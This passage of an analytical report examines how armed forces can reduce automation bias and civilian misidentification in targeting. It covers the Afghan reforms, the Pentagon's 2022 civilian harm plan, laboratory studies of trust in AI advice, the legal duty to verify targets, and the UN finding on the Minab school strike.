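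## What reduces these errors, and how good is the evidence?

The best field evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the coalition caused fewer civilian casualties after it changed how it planned operations in 2009. That evidence does not show which change helped, or whether troops misidentified fewer people. For reducing automation bias, the evidence from laboratory experiments is much stronger for making people think for themselves before they see a machine's advice than for having the machine explain its advice, which designers often propose.

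### Watching longer, knowing what is normal, describing it plainly

A soldier who is unsure what he is seeing can keep watching if he has the time and the aircraft. This helps only if he might see something that would change his mind. In Uruzgan and Kabul, observers watched for hours, but the extra time mostly led them to misread more behaviour.

A pattern-of-life baseline addresses that problem. In the example of the men by the road, it would replace the crew's guess about how many farmers dig at night with a count. But a reliable count takes a lot of watching. If 5 per cent of farmers dig on any given night, a crew that watches 20 farmers for one night has a 36 per cent chance of seeing nobody dig, and might conclude that farmers never do. If the crew sees no digging in *n* man-nights (one man watched for one night each), it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below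 about 3/*n*. To justify the belief that fewer than 0.5 per cent of farmers dig on any given night, the crew would need about 600 man-nights without a digger, and even those would be weak evidence if they all fell outside the irrigation season.

Someone who knows the area can supply the same information in a sentence. The Afghan police recognised the farmer whom American snipers had shot, but only after he was dead. Local partners can help only if they are present and somebody asks them before the shot. Their answers can also be wrong, either by mistake or because they have enemies of their own.

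A less demanding measure is neutral description, in which an observer reports "an adult carrying a long object" and gives "possibly a rifle" as a separate judgment. The observer could still misread a shadow, but the next person would see how little evidence supports the judgment. In Uruzgan, a reported child became a "possible" child and then an adolescent, and keeping the original wording might have mattered. However, neutral description makes reports slower and leaves a busy commander with more to interpret. The evidence for it comes from incidents like Uruzgan, not from any measured reduction in errors.

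### The Afghan reforms

The coalition in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties with new rules in 2005 for approving operations and with directives in 2007 and 2008. According to CNA, these efforts did not solve the problem. In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. General McChrystal, the coalition's new commander, thought such deaths were undermining the mission and made protecting the population a priority.

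Planners began to look for risks to civilians in advance and to prepare alternatives. For example, they placed snipers in key positions before an operation so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff put more effort into pattern-of-life baselines. These changes moved decisions earlier, so soldiers had fewer to make under fire. The US military also improved training before deployment and gave every soldier going to Afghanistan a handbook based on real incidents.

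Coalition forces then caused fewer civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, also claims, citing his own 2013 analysis, that the reforms had no apparent negative effect on missions and did not increase the coalition's own casualties. He says missions became more effective in some contexts.

The fall in casualties is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and much else about the war was changing. The reforms also followed an unusually bad incident, and casualties often fall after a bad period anyway. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a sustained fall, though, particularly as the earlier directives had not produced one. Checkpoint and convoy shootings in Iraq had similarly fallen, though not stopped, after American forces adopted new guidance and tactics in mid-2005.

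The evidence that the reforms reduced misidentification is weaker. Using fewer bombs and shells spares bystanders even if soldiers are no better at telling civilians from fighters. The CNA report's three examples of misidentified civilians (the farmer in the ditch, the Uruzgan convoy and the girls in Kunar) all date from 2010 or 2011, after the reforms had begun. Serious errors therefore continued, though three cases can't show that the reforms failed to reduce them.

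"No apparent cost" is also a weaker claim than "no cost". Suppose a force would have lost 300 soldiers in a year and new restrictions caused 15 more deaths. A total that size typically varies by about 17 in either direction by chance alone, and changes in the fighting can move it much further, so an analyst could easily miss the extra 15. Still, the claim is plausible, because troops who kill fewer farmers may make fewer enemies.

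American forces began using the lessons on the first day of the campaign against ISIS, which Lewis counts as a success. Yet the Pentagon's files from that air war record many of the same errors. Crews may have had the procedures but, with few troops or local partners on the ground, lacked the knowledge of civilian life that made the procedures useful.

### The 2022 plan and its red teams

In August 2022 the Pentagon tried to make such practices permanent. Its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. CNA (2024) has since analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and found four general types of failure: poor communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. The plan included measures against all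 four.

Under the plan, regional and other major commands were to set up Civilian Environment Teams to improve understanding of civilian life. Each team would eventually have about four people, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. The plan also directed intelligence officials to add information about civilian life to the national databases that planners use, where an accurate entry might have saved the school at Minab.

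To counter cognitive bias, the plan proposed training before deployment, clearer identification policies and red teams. A red team is an independent group that looks for alternatives to what the staff believe, including from civilians' point of view, and can act as a "devil's advocate". In Kabul, a red team's job would have been to argue that the man in the white Corolla was an aid worker. The plan called for the Army to open a school to train such teams, but it was designed to let commanders scale the process to the mission, so a commander in a hurry could presumably do less of it.

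A red team that argues every target is civilian gives the commander no information, because it would say the same about a real rocket depot. It becomes useful when people can check its alternative explanation. For example, if it argues that a building is a school, someone can watch whether children arrive in the morning. This takes staff and time, and works only if the commander is willing to wait for the answer. The plan includes no figures on how many errors red teams catch.

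The Pentagon's inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, and that it never fully completed any (DoD OIG, 2026). Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee decided only in December 2024 which offices had primary responsibility for the actions.

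Then officials proposed major changes to the programme. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but the department had already lost or reassigned many of the staff, stopped the committee's meetings and ended funding for a data system that was on track to open in October 2025. DoD OIG warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan to comply.

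Commanders favoured keeping the programme. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, Hegseth offered them three options in early 2025: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would make lethal operations less efficient by increasing the risk of misidentification. Commands seldom volunteer to lose staff, but their own missions would have suffered if the programme had hampered them. CERL (2025), a University of Pennsylvania centre that wanted the work to continue, accepted the critics' point that the guidance could unduly constrain soldiers who misunderstood it.

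ProPublica reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon might partly revive the programme. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had founded with the Netherlands. The Pentagon says it remains committed to its responsibilities and considers civilian protection in all phases of planning. It has also turned to software. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant meant to speed up the remaining staff's work, and an official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection". The official gave no error rates, which are needed to support that claim.

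The American air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians in the spring of 2025, after the cutbacks had begun. Most of the deaths came from two strikes, and a campaign's targets and pace also affect the toll. The deaths therefore do not prove that the plan had been working, just as the falling toll in Afghanistan does not prove that the reforms worked.

### Teaching people that the machine fails

There are controlled experiments on automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies with 19,774 participants, mostly from outside the armed forces. The studies differ too much for a single average to be informative, so the individual results are more useful.

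The simplest measure is to warn people. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, those who learned that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more made better decisions. But among 92 radiologists, positive or negative information about an AI made no significant difference overall.

Letting people see failures firsthand may have a stronger effect. In an experiment with 116 people, those who saw a system's weaknesses first later made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but also underestimated what it could do. Experts were especially sensitive to the order, and a bad first impression could leave them with lasting distrust. A training course should therefore show the system's failures in realistic proportion to its successes. In a simulation where 160 students managed uncrewed vehicles, feedback meant to help them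 adjust their trust did not work.

Teaching people the subject may help as much as teaching them about the machine. In a small study of loan decisions, people given relevant financial knowledge relied less on wrong predictions. The West Point cadets may likewise have resisted bad advice because they could recognise aircraft.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Stressing responsibility did not make the people choosing job candidates check significantly more, and Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support. That seems slightly too strong, because in an experiment published in 2000 Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. What people are accountable for probably matters, since an analyst who has to explain a late target list but never a wrong target has a reason to check less.

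### Judging first and forced pauses

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In an experiment on swapping ingredients in meals, 199 people used an AI. Some saw its answer at once, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Others had to ask for the answer, wait for it, or make their own choice first, and they followed the AI less often when it was wrong than people who saw its answer at once. All these groups did about equally well when the AI was right.

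This is among the most encouraging results in the review because participants resisted bad advice without also rejecting good advice. However, they liked and trusted these designs less, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. Users who dislike a pause may push to have it removed or stop thinking during it.

Other experiments did find drawbacks to judging first. Doctors who saw an AI's reading of a scan or heart trace before making their own were more accurate overall than those who judged first, but more easily misled by its errors. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own mistakes. If the AI agreed with them, they could also come to trust it too much later, so judging first does not consistently lead people to rely on an AI to the degree its accuracy warrants.

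In a study of 40 people who made a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion, a short deadline for the final decision increased the suggestion's influence, and a longer first look increased their trust in their own judgment. But Shaw and Nave's time limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong answers. A pause is therefore most likely to help someone who has evidence to examine.

### Explanations, uncertainty and the age of the data

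Explanations meant to help users spot an AI's bad reasoning often just make its advice more persuasive. Some of the 92 radiologists saw heatmaps, which coloured the areas the AI's suggestion was based on. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. On a drone feed, a box around a man's hands could similarly draw an operator's attention away from the children behind him.

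Changing the style of explanation has not reliably reduced over-reliance on AI. Offering several kinds of explanation did not help 41 medical staff recognise wrong recommendations. When the AI was wrong, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists most, while complex ones overloaded people choosing job candidates. The main exception is a study in which 731 people solved mazes, where explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. An explanation seems to help if checking it takes less work than doing the task alone. A dated photograph of a building meets that condition better than a list of reasons for a score.

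The evidence for showing users a system's uncertainty is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Several medical studies recommend it, but in the ingredient experiment it reduced over-reliance less than delaying the advice did. It also helps only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, and an armed force that doesn't know whom it has killed cannot easily calibrate them. A display can also discourage checking by combining everything into one score. People choosing candidates checked less when the software did this, although their decisions were no worse.

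Displaying the age of the data is meant to reduce omission errors by giving planners a reason to check when the software would otherwise show nothing. The benefit is plausible, but it is inferred from cases like Minab rather than from an experiment. If most files are old, planners will soon ignore the warning. Maven's new checks for inconsistent intelligence carry the same risk.

The effect of alerts is hard to judge even when they are widely used, as in cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could ignore some of the changes, that the update came with no training, and that its effect was unclear. Regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later. Kahn argues that armed forces are better placed because they can test systems and can train and direct their users.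 That advantage depends on good training and orders, since the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the system.

### The price of more doubt

Any measure that makes people doubt bad advice may also make them doubt good advice. Suppose that a share *q* of software's target nominations are wrong. A measure lowers the rate at which analysts accept wrong nominations by *x* and the rate at which they accept right ones by *y*. With *C* as the harm of attacking a civilian and *M* as the harm of missing a fighter, the measure is worthwhile, leaving aside the time it takes, if

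*q* × *x* × *C* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *y* × *M*

Suppose a measure cuts acceptance of wrong target nominations by 20 percentage points and of right ones by 5. In an experiment where half the nominations are wrong, it would prevent 10 mistaken attacks per 100 nominations and cause 2.5 more fighters to be missed. If only 10 per cent are wrong, it would prevent 2 mistaken attacks and cause 4.5 more fighters to be missed. In that case, the measure makes sense only if attacking a civilian is at least 2.25 times as bad as missing a fighter. Many people would accept that ratio, but a commander should know that adopting the measure means accepting it.

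Romeo and Conti found that researchers most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with wrong advice. That measure alone doesn't show whether people also rejected correct advice, so a person who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

Checks also take time. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets takes one analyst about eight hours, while making a separate 30-minute judgment on each takes 500 hours. Staff can do the longer check ahead of time for a fixed building, but for a car that may carry a bomb, they may have to choose between a quick check and none. Kahn warns that simply putting a person in front of the machine can add to the mental load on people already under stress, and so increase the risk of accidents.

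### How the measures compare

Field evidence is not always stronger than experimental evidence. Researchers can isolate a cause with a randomised experiment but not with the Afghan record, although the record comes from a real war and the experiment's results may not apply to one.

| Type of evidence | Measures | What supports them |
|---|---|---|
| Field | The Afghan reforms as a package; the 2005 checkpoint and convoy changes in Iraq; operations with local forces | Fewer civilian casualties, without a controlled comparison |
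| Laboratory only, fairly encouraging | Judging first, forced pauses, warnings about errors, early exposure to failures, subject knowledge | Less reliance on wrong advice or more checking, sometimes with more distrust of good advice |
| Laboratory only, mixed or poor | Accountability, most explanations, displays of uncertainty, feedback on trust | Conflicting results, little benefit or, for some explanations, more reliance on wrong advice |
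| Neither | Red teams, neutral description, displays of data age, Maven's new checks | Reasoning from past mistakes, and anecdotal reports of anomalies that Maven caught |

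## What does the law ask of someone who relies on a machine's advice?

The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to rely on a machine's advice, but they must still make any feasible check that could show a target to be civilian. Someone who skips such a check can break the law even if they honestly believe the target is lawful. Courts would rarely treat this as a crime, because the relevant war crimes require intent or, on some readings, awareness of a serious risk. A person who trusts the machine completely may have neither the intent nor the awareness.

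### The duty to verify

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are one. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment.

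The presumption of civilian status applies only in cases of doubt, so it may not apply when automation bias leads an analyst to trust a label. But Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, however confident they are. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but they are still bound by custom, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The United States and Israel accept distinction as custom. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is probably custom too, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Pentagon used to deny in its law of war manual that custom included a presumption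 of civilian status, but in a July 2023 revision it told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Türkiye is more guarded and said at talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that joining a consensus on the text did not mean accepting it as settled custom.

"Feasible" usually means practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf points out that an attacker may therefore weigh the drawbacks of a check, such as delay or danger to his own troops, against the number of civilians it would spare. Those drawbacks do not excuse deliberately attacking civilians. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so little was feasible for them. Staff with years to examine a fixed building can do far more.

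### Decisions made before the last human check

Most legal writing about decision-support systems focuses on how much time operators have and what biases they bring. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers earlier decisions. He uses Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as illustrations, without accepting that Israel used them as reported. The table applies the stages he identifies to the claims in +972 Magazine.

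| Stage | What someone decides | How it could put a civilian on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | All members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets | The definition of "member" includes civil defence workers |
| Choice of method | Software will classify residents | The software cannot see something that a person would notice |
| Choice of features | Frequent changes of phone or address count against someone | Displaced families change both |
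| Classification | This resident's score is high enough | The software errs and the reviewer misses it |
| Identification and location | The person with this phone is the resident on the list | He has given the phone to his son |

Wolf gives a persuasive reason for extending the duty this far. If the duty covered only whether a factory is a lawful target, an air force could study the factory carefully and then lawfully bomb the wrong building through sloppy identification. In 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attack's planners had mistaken it for another building.

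Errors at different stages also accumulate. Suppose one program classifies people correctly nine times in ten, and a second locates the right person nine times in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be right in about 81 of 100 cases. A commander who knows only the first figure will expect about 10 mistakes in 100 cases, rather than 19.

### When is a mistake reasonable?

Courts judge a commander by what he knew or could have known, not by what investigators discover later. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared him of that charge in 1948 because the devastation had appeared necessary to him at the time. Lawyers now generally expect such a belief to be reasonable as well as honest. Several states declared when they joined Additional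 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them, which includes facts they could easily have looked up.

Trusting a usually accurate system can be a reasonable basis for believing that a target is lawful, but the attacker may still not have done enough to verify it. Suppose software gives a planner a list of 1,000 buildings to attack, of which 50 are civilian, and that spending ten minutes per building on recent images would identify 40 of those 50. The planner has a 95 per cent chance of being right about any one building, but checking the whole list would spare 40 civilian buildings and take four analysts about a week. If the attack can wait a week, the check is feasible, and a planner who skips it has not done everything feasible to verify the targets. If the enemy is about to launch rockets from one of the buildings, checking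 that building may not be feasible.

A system's average accuracy is also a poor guide to a case with contrary evidence. Suppose the planner does open an image and sees a playground. Playgrounds are visible at 60 per cent of the civilian buildings on the list and 1 per cent of the military ones. The odds that the building is military therefore fall from 950:50 to 9.5:30, which lowers the probability from 95 per cent to 24 per cent. It would be unreasonable for him to approve the target on the grounds that the software is usually right.

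The accuracy figure must itself be reliable. A supplier's claim or a test from an earlier stage of the war is poor evidence for it. For example, Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy could not justify relying on the system once the army had lowered the threshold.

### Can a court punish the person who followed the advice?

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An analyst who sincerely believed a machine's wrong label would therefore probably escape conviction, however careless he was.

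The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not merely negligently. On that reading, an analyst could be guilty if he approved a strike knowing that the software was often wrong about people like the one on his screen, but not if he never considered that it might be wrong. Automation bias can therefore work as a defence, since the more completely he trusted the machine, the harder it is to prove that he knew of the risk.

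The United States has usually disciplined people for such mistakes or taken no action. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the attack a war crime because they had not intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, and nobody faced criminal charges.

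Some scholars think criminal law leaves a gap in responsibility. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The gap is smaller for decision-support systems, because somebody approved the target and a court can ask what that person knew. Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Extending her proposal to mistaken strikes made on software's advice would compensate families without requiring proof of what an analyst was thinking, though it would not punish anyone.

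### What commanders owe

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, but that rule is of little use when a subordinate makes an honest mistake, because the mistake may not be a crime. The commander also has his own duty to verify targets, which applies whether or not the subordinate is guilty. According to a summary from the Yugoslavia tribunal quoted by Wolf, a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

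The summary comes from a 2000 report to the tribunal's prosecutor, not a judgment. On the Belgrade embassy, the same report concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. A commander whose target file came from an intelligence agency's database could make the same argument.

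A commander who knows that his operators defer to software has reason to believe that their approvals add little, so he can't reasonably count them as verification. He could plant known errors among the software's target nominations to see how many the operators catch, give them more time, or attack fewer targets. If he does none of this when he could, he may have breached his duty even if every operator acted in good faith. On the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading, he might also be reckless.

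### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the Minab school was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was military was more than negligence. It said the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and had been reckless about that risk.

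According to the mission, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but American officials speaking to journalists blamed the outdated database entry. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different checks, since a recent photograph could show that the site was a school without showing whether a commander was inside.

A finding of recklessness depends mostly on who was aware of the risk. If the planners expected Maven to flag outdated files and assumed that any file it didn't flag was current, they may not have known of any particular risk at this building. Their superiors may have known that some files were old. Suppose a commander knows that ten of 1,000 target files are wrong but not which ten. The risk for each building is 1 per cent, which a court might not call substantial. But if he orders strikes on all 1,000 without further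 checks, he can be certain of hitting civilian sites. Whether he was reckless then depends on whether a court assesses the risk for each building or for the whole list. The whole list seems the better choice, because his decision covered all 1,000 strikes.

The mission's choice of crime is also debatable. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, a term that in the protocol includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. But Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. A precise strike on a building that the attacker wrongly believes to be military is not the usual example of an indiscriminate attack. The label makes sense if firing at a building without finding out what it is counts as failing to direct the attack at a military objective.

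"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial, and the findings are not legally binding. The quoted reasoning attributes awareness to the United States, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was aware. According to the newsletter article Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. If so, they probably had to infer what American officers knew.

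The United States has not publicly responded to the mission's reasoning. A White House spokesperson said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because of the council's bias. In June, President Trump had said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the mission accused the United States of recklessness, which does not require attacking the school on purpose.

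Independent lawyers began to examine the strike well before the mission reported. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis published within a month of the strike, treats it as an intelligence failure that the law of armed conflict obliges armed forces to learn from. That obligation matters whether or not anyone committed a crime, because a military that never corrects its files will find it harder to argue that its next such mistake was reasonable.

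### Instruments that name automation bias

Two international texts mention automation bias, and neither is binding. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Its remedy for automation bias is training, which in the flight experiments reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

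The other text comes from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, says that states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft also calls for realistic testing, understandable displays and training, and says that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted stronger wording, and in *Box IV* (2026) it asked the experts to delete a phrase that set these measures apart from states' legal obligations.

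At least one delegation still supported the provisions on automation bias during the final week of talks, according to another United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria then complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, so the December wording may not match the final wording. One late change weakened the protection against over-reliance. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's abilities and limits. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that the September draft required only that they can be understood. A weapon with a clear manual would therefore meet the September requirement even if no operator had read the manual.

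In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers one day and be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. Any target file that records how people once used a building carries the same risk.

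In November, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. The convention operates by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference reached a compromise on 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity.

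Even a binding version of the experts' text would probably not apply to systems like Maven or Lavender. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The chair later recorded that a system's capability matters, not its intended purpose. On that reading, the definition could cover a Patriot battery even when a person approves each shot, because the battery also has an automatic mode. It would not cover software that only recommends targets unless an armed force connected it to weapons that fire without anyone's approval. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that the debate over autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from such software, even though the software can narrow a person's role in choosing targets. For now,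 the main binding protection against misplaced trust in it is the general duty to verify, which predates the software.
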